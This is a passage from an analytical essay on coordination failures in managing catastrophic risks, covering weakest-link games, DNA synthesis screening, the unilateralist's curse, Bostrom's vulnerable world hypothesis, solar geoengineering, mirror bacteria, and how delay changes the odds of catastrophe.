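Group size matters so much because picking 7 pays off only if all the other players pick it too. Suppose a player expects each of the others to pick either 7 or 1. Picking 7 earns $1.30 if they all pick 7 and 10 cents if any of them picks 1, while picking 1 earns a certain 70 cents. Picking 7 is therefore worth the risk only if the chance that all the others pick it is above one half. In a pair, the player has to be only slightly more than 50% sure of one person. In a group of fifteen, even 95% confidence in each of the other fourteen is not enough, because the chance that they all pick 7 is 0.95^14, or about 49%.

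Coordination also depended on the cost of caution. When Van Huyck and colleagues removed the charge for picking a high number, players quickly moved to the best outcome. When the charge was restored, coordination collapsed again.

Devetag and Ortmann reviewed the experiments that followed and concluded that such failures are probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. Players did better when the best outcome paid more or effort cost less, and longer games with smaller steps between choices also seemed to help. Weber found that a large group can succeed if it grows from a small one. Some groups that started with two players and grew to twelve kept the lowest number chosen above 1, and some kept it at 7. No group managed this if it started with twelve players or if its newcomers had not seen the earlier results.

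The economist Arno Riedl and co-authors let players in an experiment choose whom to interact with. Players who made a lot of effort excluded those who did not, and the excluded players learned to try harder. Groups then reached the best outcome regardless of their size.

Neither remedy transfers easily to a worldwide danger. The people waiting to join Weber's groups could do no harm until they entered the game, whereas a developer outside a treaty can already cause a catastrophe. Airlines can refuse to deal with a careless airline, but a country can't opt out of a pandemic that begins in another country's laboratory.

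### When nobody knows how much care is enough

In real weakest-link problems, the actors may also be unsure what standard they all have to meet. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, gave each member of a ten-person group 20 tokens. Every member had to contribute at least a threshold amount, or all ten would lose €15. Some groups knew the threshold was 15 tokens, while others knew only that it lay between 14 and 16, or between 10 and 20. Before deciding, the players made non-binding announcements of what they intended to give.

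Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold reached it. When groups knew only a range for the threshold, their average chance of success was 46% if the range was narrow and 15% if it was wide. Average contributions hardly changed. The chance of success fell because of a few people. When the range was wide, 5% of players gave nothing, and the others could not make up for them. If 5% of people give nothing, about 40% of randomly formed groups of ten will include at least one of them. In the experiment, four groups in ten were certain to fail because someone had given less than the lowest possible threshold.

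For comparison, Carlsson and colleagues ran the same game under the sum rule and found that uncertainty made no significant difference. The success rate was 60% with a known threshold and averaged 50% with the wide range. This conflicts with the collapse that Barrett and Dannenberg found under the sum rule, and Carlsson and colleagues could not fully explain why. Their players mostly kept their promises, unlike the earlier players, and had no practice rounds in which to see how others behaved.

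The results also run against the theory, which predicts that a wide range of possible thresholds will destroy cooperation under the sum rule but not necessarily under a weakest-link rule. Under the weakest-link rule, each player can still ruin the outcome and so has a reason to contribute. But players have this reason only if they trust the other nine, and promises helped to create that trust. With a known threshold, 30% of weakest-link groups succeeded without promises and 90% with them. With the wide range, promises raised the average chance of success only from 2% to 15%.

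### Precautions that depend on the neighbours

Many shared dangers fall between the sum rule and a strict weakest-link rule. An airline that checks its own passengers' luggage removes part of its risk, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that does not check. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) modeled such cases in *Interdependent Security*, starting with airlines.

In a model with two actors, an unprotected actor has a chance *p* of causing a disaster that brings it a loss *L*. A disaster can also spread to an actor from an unprotected neighbour, with chance *q*. Each actor can suffer the loss only once. Investing in protection removes an actor's own *p* but does not reduce *q*.

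If the neighbour has invested, protection lowers the chance of loss from *p* to zero, so it is worth *pL*. If the neighbour has not invested, an unprotected actor escapes harm only when both dangers fail to strike, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Its chance of loss is therefore *p* + *q* − *pq*. Protection lowers this to *q*, a reduction of *p*(1 − *q*). An actor therefore invests under these conditions:

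cost < *p*(1 − *q*)*L* if the neighbour does not invest

cost < *pL* if the neighbour does

With *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2 and *L* = 1,000, protection is worth 80 to an actor whose neighbour is unprotected and 100 to one whose neighbour is protected. If it costs 90, each actor invests only if it expects the other to. When both invest, each pays 90 and suffers no loss. When neither does, each faces a 28% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 280, which leaves it 190 worse off than if both had invested. But an actor that invests alone pays 90 and still has an expected loss of 200, a total of 290, which is 10 more than if it had not invested.

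The problem can grow with the number of unprotected actors. If *k* neighbours are unprotected and each can independently pass on a disaster, protection is worth *p*(1 − *q*)^*k* × *L*. With nine such neighbours, it is worth about 13 instead of 80. Kunreuther and Heal found that in some situations the incentive to protect oneself approaches zero as more actors go unprotected.

### How a few can tip the rest

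The same dependence can also increase safety. In the two-actor example, a subsidy of slightly more than 10 is enough to make one actor invest, and the other then invests at its own expense. Once both are protected, the first would keep investing without the subsidy, because protection is now worth 100 to it.

A minority can have this effect in a larger group. Suppose there are ten actors with the same *p*, *L* and cost of 90, but each unprotected actor has only a 2% chance of passing a disaster to any given neighbour. Protection is then worth 88.6 to an actor with six unprotected neighbours, which is less than it costs, but 90.4 to an actor with five. If four of the ten commit to investing, each of the remaining six has only five unprotected neighbours, so they all gain by investing too. If only three commit, each of the other seven still has six unprotected neighbours and would lose by investing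 alone.

When actors differ, one actor's investment in protection may be enough to tip the others into investing. Suppose one large airline has a 15% chance of passing a disaster to each of the others, while nine small ones have a 1.2% chance each. Protection is worth 77 to a small airline while the large one is unprotected, but 91 once the large one invests, so all nine then invest too. Heal and Kunreuther (2007) proved in *Modeling interdependent risks* that, in their model, the smallest coalition able to tip the others is also the cheapest way to do it. They also gave conditions for cascades, in which the first actors to follow make it worthwhile for others to do the same.

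A small coalition can therefore sometimes achieve far more than its coverage suggests, but only if the remaining actors suffer from their own carelessness and protection costs them less than *pL*. Otherwise, one careless actor can make a more careful one give up. For example, if protection would cost one of two neighbours 150, it will never invest, because it can gain at most 100. Protection would cost the other neighbour 90, but its benefit is only 80 while the first is unprotected, so the second does not invest either.

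### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order for laboratories around the world. Some of it could help a malicious buyer produce a dangerous virus, so many companies check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A buyer refused by one company can approach another, so this safeguard depends on the least careful company.

Screening began as a voluntary practice. Private groups started work on safeguards after scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus in 2002, and screening software for gene-synthesis companies followed in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009 whose members agree to screen, has long said that its members hold about 80% of world gene-synthesis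 capacity.

The United States has tried to extend this coverage through its research budget. In April 2024 the White House released a framework that required scientists with federal life-sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screen. An executive order of 5 May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's page on the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027.

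The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes the new rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

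The rules do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both covered and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Unlike an airline, the supplier would bear only a tiny part of the harm if a buyer misused its product, so its *pL* is small however many of its competitors screen. Safety alone is therefore unlikely to tip it into screening.

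Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American market-access requirements could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want to sell in the United States. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives.

A law could cover suppliers directly. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene-synthesis companies to screen orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two and cover every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers.

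The industry has largely supported such rules. Many leading American biotechnology companies already follow the standards in the Senate bill, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026). In June, heads of DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Companies that already pay for screening have a commercial reason to want it made compulsory, since they compete with companies that skip it.

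### A buyer who tries several suppliers

If suppliers with 80% of the market screen perfectly, and dangerous orders arrive at random, screening stops 80% of them. But a determined buyer will try again after a refusal. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of reaching a supplier that screens, the chance that all five attempts do so is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The buyer therefore has about a 67% chance of reaching at least one supplier that does not screen.

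Higher coverage reduces the risk, and the last few percentage points matter a great deal. A buyer who makes five attempts will reach an unscreened supplier 23% of the time at 95% coverage, and 5% of the time at 99%. Imperfect screening lowers effective coverage. If 80% of suppliers screen but only nine in ten of those would recognise a dangerous order, effective coverage is 72%, and a buyer who makes five attempts will succeed 81% of the time. Unlike vaccination, screening has no threshold above which the remaining gaps stop mattering, because buyers can keep looking for one.

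Even these figures assume that the buyer chooses suppliers blindly. A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen would need only one attempt, and 80% coverage would give no protection. For this reason, the biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio aims for uncertainty as well as coverage. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the goal that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030, with enough ambiguity that a malicious buyer cannot easily tell which ones might let an order through. This target is a share of companies, so the share of the market it covers depends on the size of the companies that screen. If the largest ones do, the fifth that do not could have a very small share of sales and still be enough for a buyer who found them.

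### What partial screening still achieves

The calculation for five attempts leaves out any risk to the buyer from being refused. Each attempt carries a risk if suppliers report suspicious orders and the authorities act on the reports. If every attempt with a screening supplier had a 50% chance of leading to the buyer's arrest, the chance of reaching an unscreened supplier within five attempts at 80% coverage would fall from 67% to 33%. If every such attempt led to arrest, the chance would fall to 20%, and screening would again stop 80% of dangerous buyers, including persistent ones.

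The 2026 policy makes this more plausible in the United States. According to NTI, verified screening systems will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and NIST will standardise how quickly reports must arrive. The open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* argues that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know that investigators can trace it. That is reasonable for someone who fears arrest, but traceability may not deter a person who expects to die in an attack or a government that protects its own scientists.

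Partial screening also works best against less capable people, who may give up after one refusal or fail to find another supplier. Suppose 90% of malicious buyers try once and the other 10% try five times. With 80% coverage and no arrests, screening stops about 75% of these buyers. But if the persistent buyers are ten times as likely to turn the material into a weapon, screening removes only 55% of the danger. The benefit in this hypothetical case is still substantial, but counting blocked buyers would overstate it.

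Several biosecurity experts cited in a Chinese news report by 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, take a similar view of the American policy on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts whether NIST will have enough money for it. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make misuse harder, and hopes it will push companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it applies only in the United States, and that synthesis is not the only way to obtain dangerous material.

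The Senate bill describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader system (U.S. Senate, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*). Gronvall wants more money for vaccine development and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one. Vaccines and prepared hospitals would protect people whichever supplier had filled the order.

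## Risks that a single actor can bring about

A buyer who searches for a DNA supplier that does not screen means to do harm, but a single actor can also cause a disaster while trying to do good, if a technology lets it act without anyone else's consent. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported one or two dozen European rabbits, reportedly believing that so few could not do much damage. Many other settlers could have released rabbits but had not. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

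*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the rabbits to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. The curse arises when each of several actors can take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement of whether the step would do good. A harmful step goes ahead as soon as one of them wrongly approves of it.

### Ten deciders and one harmful idea

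In the model, every actor wants only the common good. Each estimates the value of the step with a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high. Let *p* be the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one. If the errors are independent, all *n* actors hold back with a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n*, so

chance that someone acts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each decider independently has a 5% chance of taking the harmful step, the chance that at least one of ten takes it is about 40%, even though none of them is more reckless or error-prone than a lone decider would be.

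*p* depends on how bad the step is compared with the typical error in estimates of its value. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the step's true value is −1, *p* is 16%, and the chance that at least one of four deciders acts is about 50%. If the true value is −3, *p* is about 0.1%, and the chance is only 1.3% even with ten deciders. Well-meaning people are therefore unlikely to act on an obviously terrible idea, and the curse matters most for harmful ideas that are hard to judge.

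Partial coordination reduces the number of independent deciders. If eight of the ten agree to decide as one, three deciders remain and the chance of action falls from 40% to 14%. This assumes the eight together are as fallible as any one of them. If the eight instead decide by majority vote, at least five would have to make the same mistake independently, which almost never happens. The remaining risk is then just under 10%, and nearly all of it comes from the two outsiders.

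As with other voluntary agreements, the actors who see the least danger are the most likely to stay out, which reduces the benefit. If two outsiders each have a 20% chance of approving the harmful step and the eight members each have a 5% chance, the agreement lowers the chance that anyone acts only from 58% to 39%. The agreement also protects less as harmful proposals accumulate. If three deciders each have a 5% chance of approving any given proposal, the chance that at least one of ten separate harmful proposals goes ahead is 79%.

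All these figures change if the actors' errors are correlated. Ten governments that rely entirely on the same flawed study behave like a single government, so the chance that at least one acts is 5%. If half the variance of each government's error is shared with the others, the chance is about 25%. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also weaken remedies such as voting, because a vote among ten governments that all trust the same study is no more reliable than the study.

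### Pooling, voting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that actors share their data and reasoning. That can be slow and expensive, and the actors may not know who the others are. If they disagree about whether to publish a dangerous discovery, explaining the discovery to the others could itself cause the harm. People also continue to disagree after seeing the same evidence.

An actor can partly correct its own judgement without consulting anyone. In an auction, the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth, so a sensible bidder offers less than its own estimate. An actor deciding whether to take a unilateral step can reason in the same way. Its decision matters only if nobody else acts, and the others' restraint suggests that they expect harm. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high an actor's estimate of the step's value should be before it acts, assuming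 that the value and the errors in the actors' estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should act on any estimate above zero. Two actors should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require one above 1.

*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows that such caution helps but leaves many mistakes. Suppose that 15 scientists can each publish a discovery that is equally likely to be useful or harmful, and that each scientist's private impression is right 75% of the time. If all of them followed their impressions, the silence of the others would be strong evidence of harm, and a scientist with a favourable impression should stay silent too. But if all of them always stayed silent, their silence would reveal nothing, and that scientist should publish. The balance lies in between: a scientist with a favourable impression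 publishes with a probability of about 15%. The essay's formulas give these results:

| Rule the 15 scientists follow | Chance that a harmful discovery gets out | Chance that a useful one stays unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own impression | 99% | Almost 0 |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| All obey a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Voting works best because it uses everyone's information, but it requires outvoted members to obey the result. They may still believe that the majority is wrong, a kind of deference that Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest member of a group decide, can help by reducing the chance of a mistake to that of a lone decider.

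Molecular biologists deferred to one another in this way in the 1970s. In mid-1974 a large group of American scientists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

Deferring to national law may not be enough when the effects of research cross borders. Even if every scientist obeys the law, if each country decides separately, the country with the most favourable view of the research will allow it, so the curse then applies to countries rather than to individual scientists.

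A vote also raises the question of who should take part. A vote among those able to act may favour enthusiasts, because sceptics may never have developed the ability. Suppose also that four of five nations able to cool the planet promise to obey a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to proceed whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding the fifth nation, because it would otherwise influence the others without giving anything up. Exclusion might push that nation to make the same promise, but would not stop it from acting.

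### When deference does harm

A rule against lone action would also have prevented some admirable acts. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about American policy in Vietnam. Most officials with access presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another essay from LessWrong, adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It argues that conformity, group loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already suppress too much independent action, and that another reason to defer to others would slow progress further.

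Bostrom and colleagues accept that lone action may have done more good than harm so far. But they argue that people may remember its successes better than its failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse brought them closer to the right balance. The historical examples are also a poor guide to irreversible acts, since doctors could have stopped washing their hands if Semmelweis had been wrong.

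Deference can also strengthen groups that ought to be weak. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, each of whom could break it up by withdrawing. Society is better off if each boss acts alone whenever that seems best to him.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory of the curse but argues that institutions often make individual restraint unnecessary. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for testing, because later trials are meant to catch any dangers. Armstrong sees more need for restraint with new technologies, in poorly regulated areas, and where an extreme disaster is possible but unlikely. There is little data on such disasters, so estimates of their risk rely on models and vary widely, which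 makes it more likely that someone will be far too optimistic.

Giving every actor a veto, as the United Nations Security Council does for its permanent members, produces the opposite error. If ten actors must all consent to a beneficial step and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 40% chance that at least one blocks it. A rule between these extremes can do better than either. If any two of the ten can authorise a step together, the chance that a harmful one goes ahead falls from 40%, when any one can act alone, to about 9%, and a beneficial one needs two supporters instead of ten. But the rule has to bind all ten, because any actor outside it can still act alone.

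### What a vulnerable world would require

The unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone means well. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* drops that assumption. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

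In Bostrom's main example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Physicists did not know this when they began to study nuclear chain reactions, so Bostrom considers it lucky that bombs turned out to be hard to make. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and protecting against them requires very different degrees of compliance.

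| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the devastation | Compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | A few people willing to destroy, even at great cost to themselves | Practically everyone, in every country |
| 2a | "Safe first strike", where whoever attacks first escapes retaliation | Powerful states with strong incentives to attack | Every state able to strike |
| 2b | "Worse global warming", where the climate is several times as sensitive to emissions | A great many people who each do slight harm | Most people and states |
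| 0 | "Surprising strangelets", where a physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Actors who overlook a hidden danger | Coordination alone does not help, because the actors would agree to go ahead |

Type 1 risks leave the least room for partial coordination. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million is 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If a coalition of states stopped 99% of them, 80 would remain. If each had a bomb, they could destroy 80 cities, and just one of them with a sufficiently deadly microbe could kill billions.

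For the same reason, reducing the number of such people helps only a little. Bostrom estimates that halving it would lower type 1 risk by 5% or 10%. The number of attackers a given technology would require is very uncertain and could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of six powers of ten on a logarithmic scale, halving the number of potential attackers removes about 5% of the range. If the range is three powers of ten, halving removes about 10%.

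Under type 2a, the danger comes from a small group of states, and a change of attitude in a few of them could remove much of it. Bostrom notes that a first-strike advantage would be far less alarming between countries with relations like those of Finland and Sweden. Under type 2b, the damage builds up slowly and governments can punish polluters afterwards, so a few violations are tolerable.

The remedy for type 0 is better knowledge. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. A similar mistake about an earlier question, whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, would have been fatal.

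### Surveillance, world government and their critics

To protect the world against type 1 dangers in general, Bostrom considers a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would look for signs of an attack and alert officers, who could send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. For type 2 dangers, he considers a global institution able to make states cooperate even when their vital security interests are at stake. Some technologies would require both, because one state that refused to police its population could endanger all the others.

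Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could entrench a tyranny, and he does not conclude that the world should create them. He argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to do so, to be weighed against other considerations. He also warns that waiting for clear evidence could be fatal, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might spread in days.

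The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, questions whether individuals are becoming more destructive. He had seen no data showing this trend, and quotes Sandberg, who had looked for it and found nothing strong. This is good evidence against a steady rise, but weaker evidence against the sudden jump that Bostrom fears. Hanson also warns against basing policy on extreme cases, because it is hard to weigh an unlikely disaster from too little government against an unlikely disaster from too much.

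In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok sees a global surveillance state as a catastrophic risk in its own right. States have committed many of the worst mass killings in history, and a world state would have no rivals to restrain it. It would also have reasons to develop dangerous technologies itself, including nuclear weapons to prevent rebellion and AI to watch the population. Tabarrok would rather speed up technology as a whole, so that protective inventions arrive sooner. Better vaccines and protective equipment could counter an engineered disease without anyone having to watch every laboratory.

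This alternative needs every dangerous technology to have an antidote that arrives in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about that, because some future weapons may be much easier to build than to defend against. It suggests that surveillance might carry less risk of abuse if AI systems did the monitoring and then had their memories wiped. Tabarrok's argument about selective bans is more persuasive. If international bodies banned a cheaper method of enriching uranium, companies that make fuel for power stations would obey, but a state that wanted a bomb, such as North Korea, could still use it. A partial ban might therefore suppress a technology's peaceful uses more than its dangerous ones.

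In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes two measures that require no surveillance state. Researchers would map possible future technologies to identify the dangerous ones in advance, and governments would resist totalitarianism, which Ćirković believes drives some of its victims to want civilization destroyed. The effect is named after a character in the novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence for a general effect, and by Bostrom's arithmetic, even doubling the number of people who want civilization destroyed would increase type 1 risk only modestly.

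### Solar geoengineering and the free driver

Solar geoengineering would give one state the power to change the climate for everyone. The best-known method is to spray reflective particles, usually sulphates, into the stratosphere. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a programme would cost an average of about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years, which dozens of countries could afford.

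Bostrom and colleagues imagine that twenty nations can each cool the planet, and that nineteen decide against it but one goes ahead because of an error of judgement. Countries could also disagree because they want different things. Spraying aerosols into the stratosphere would affect some regions more than others, and it cannot minimise changes in temperature and rainfall at the same time, as *A Risk-Based Framework for Assessing the Effectiveness of Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* explains. A hot country might want far more cooling than a cold one, and pooling evidence would not resolve that disagreement.

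In 2015 the economist Martin Weitzman called this the free-driver problem. A free driver supplies so much of something cheap that others suffer from it, whereas a free rider contributes too little.

Suppose two countries want no cooling, two want half a degree and one wants a degree and a half. Each country's loss is the square of the gap between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets, and spraying costs almost nothing. The country that wants the most cooling keeps spraying until the world has cooled by a degree and a half. The losses add up to 6.5, compared with 2.75 if nobody sprayed and 1.5 if the world had cooled by half a degree.

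If the other four agree on half a degree of cooling, the fifth adds another degree. A coalition of four out of five has no effect because the best-shot rule applies, in this case to cooling, which can be harmful in excess. The four could instead pay the fifth to stop at half a degree. Stopping there would cost the fifth country 1 and save the others 6, so all five could gain. But the payment would also reward a country for threatening to overcool the planet.

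Anna Lou Abatayo and colleagues tested free driving in a laboratory experiment in 2020. Players who preferred different amounts of geoengineering chose how much to contribute, and the total affected everyone. The groups produced more geoengineering than was best for them as a whole, as Weitzman's theory predicts. In a version where players could also counteract one another's efforts, losses were heavy, payoffs were very unequal, and larger groups did worse than pairs.

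The experiment left out much of what restrains governments. Armstrong doubts that a single city would start a major project over the world's objections, because states are used to settling such matters by negotiation. A free driver would also need special aircraft and regular flights that other countries could observe. Sulphate particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so the flights would have to continue for the cooling to last. Other countries would have time to threaten trade sanctions or offer a deal, although suddenly ending a large programme would cause rapid warming.

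Private companies have also entered the field. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for more. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but in January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit such experiments. Stardust, an American-Israeli company that is developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million in 2025 and says it would deploy the technology only for governments. Such a company could still increase the number of possible free drivers by selling the technology to states that could not develop it alone.

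### Mirror life while few can build it

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would use the reverse. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

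*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) concluded that scientists should not create mirror organisms. The article had 38 authors in nine countries and was accompanied by a 300-page technical report. JCVI's *Researchers call global discussion about possible risks mirror bacteria* estimated that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, while *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years.

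The danger of mirror bacteria is uncertain. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that they might find few nutrients they could use, but that they could still spread if nothing ate them, and that scientists could engineer them to digest ordinary nutrients. Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, said that there was too little information to estimate the risk definitively, but that a mirror cell would be extremely hard to undo once it existed (IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*). The unilateralist's curse does the most damage in cases like this, where a single laboratory could take an irreversible step whose risks are highly uncertain.

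Restraint has been easy so far. Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*, by members of the same group, reports that only a few scientists had the long-term goal of building a mirror bacterium. Some of the 38 authors had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it, and they do not believe that anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria. A small group could therefore include nearly all the people most likely to succeed, and they could discuss the danger directly. They also had little to give up, since no company depended on mirror bacteria and the expected benefits were modest. Restraint is much harder once a technology supports careers and profits.

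Technical progress ends this advantage by giving more actors the ability to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that five laboratories can build a dangerous organism and four of them promise not to. If the fifth has a 1% chance of going ahead each year, the annual risk is 1%. Now suppose that a hundred laboratories gain the ability and no new ones join the agreement. If each of the 96 outsiders has the same 1% chance, the annual risk is 62%. The agreement now covers 4% of the capable laboratories instead of 80%, although every member has kept its promise. Research on mirror molecules could speed up the spread of this ability. The molecules have possible uses as drugs, so researchers have good reason to improve the methods for making them, and some of those methods would also help to build a mirror cell.

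Suspicion can end restraint even while few actors have the ability to cause a catastrophe. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which helped start the British atomic project. He later concluded that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed.

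People who want restraint also have to decide how much to reveal. The physicist Leo Szilard faced this problem when he tried to persuade colleagues not to publish research on chain reactions. If he gave no reason, few would listen, but explaining the danger would spread the idea. The mirror-life group chose to publish. A mirror organism was at least ten years away, so a public warning gave little immediate help to anyone who wanted to build one, and it could reach scientists who had not yet entered the field.

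A promise among today's researchers does not bind researchers who enter the field later. The group recommended a ban on research that aims to create mirror bacteria. The ban would also apply to newcomers, but only where governments or funders adopted it.

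## When delay prevents a catastrophe and when it only postpones one

If eight of the ten developers stop for 20 years, the probability of catastrophe over that period falls from 63% to 18%. If they stop for 200 years, it falls only from nearly 100% to 86%. The risk keeps accumulating even if nobody breaks the agreement, because the two outsiders still add 1% a year. On average, the catastrophe comes after 20 years without the agreement and after 100 years with it.

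The early gain would become permanent if something ended the danger in year 20. The probability of ever suffering the catastrophe would then be 18% instead of 63%. Such a change, called lasting protection, could be a defence that works against anyone who misuses the technology, or a safety method so cheap that every developer adopts it.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers possible ways to stop competition from pushing the world in a direction almost nobody would choose: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. Any of these could also end a technological danger. But a government or treaty protects people only while it lasts, whereas a strong defence would protect them even from actors who refuse to cooperate.

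### A race between protection and catastrophe

Nobody knows in advance when lasting protection will arrive, so it needs a rate of its own. Let *h* be the hazard and *s* the chance per year that protection arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. Suppose that both are constant and independent of each other. The chance that neither event has happened after *t* years is exp(−(*h* + *s*)*t*). The chance that the catastrophe then happens in the next short interval *dt* is *h* *dt*. Adding up these chances over all future time gives

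probability of ever suffering the catastrophe = ∫ *h* exp(−(*h* + *s*)*t*) *dt* = *h*/(*h* + *s*)

This probability depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Their sum determines the time until one of the events occurs, which averages 1/(*h* + *s*) years.

| Case | *h* per year | *s* per year | Chance of ever suffering the catastrophe | Average wait for either event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 2% | One half | 25 years |
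| Hazard halved | 1% | 2% | One third | 33 years |
| Both halved | 1% | 1% | One half | 50 years |
| Protection twice as fast | 2% | 4% | One third | 17 years |
| No protection possible | 2% | 0 | Certain | 50 years |

Halving both the hazard rate and the rate of protection only postpones the outcome. An agreement could have this effect if it slowed safety research as much as it slowed dangerous work. Doubling the rate of protection lowers the chance of catastrophe as much as halving the hazard rate does, and it ends the danger sooner.

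In the ten-developer example, suppose that protection arrives at a rate *s* of 2% a year. Without an agreement, the chance of ever suffering the catastrophe is 5/(5 + 2), or 71%. If eight developers stop and *s* stays the same, the chance is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. But the ten developers may also be the ones looking for protection. If each contributes a tenth of the 2% and the eight stop all their work, *s* falls to 0.4% and the chance is 71% again. If the eight instead move their staff to safety research and raise *s* to 4%, the chance falls to 20%.

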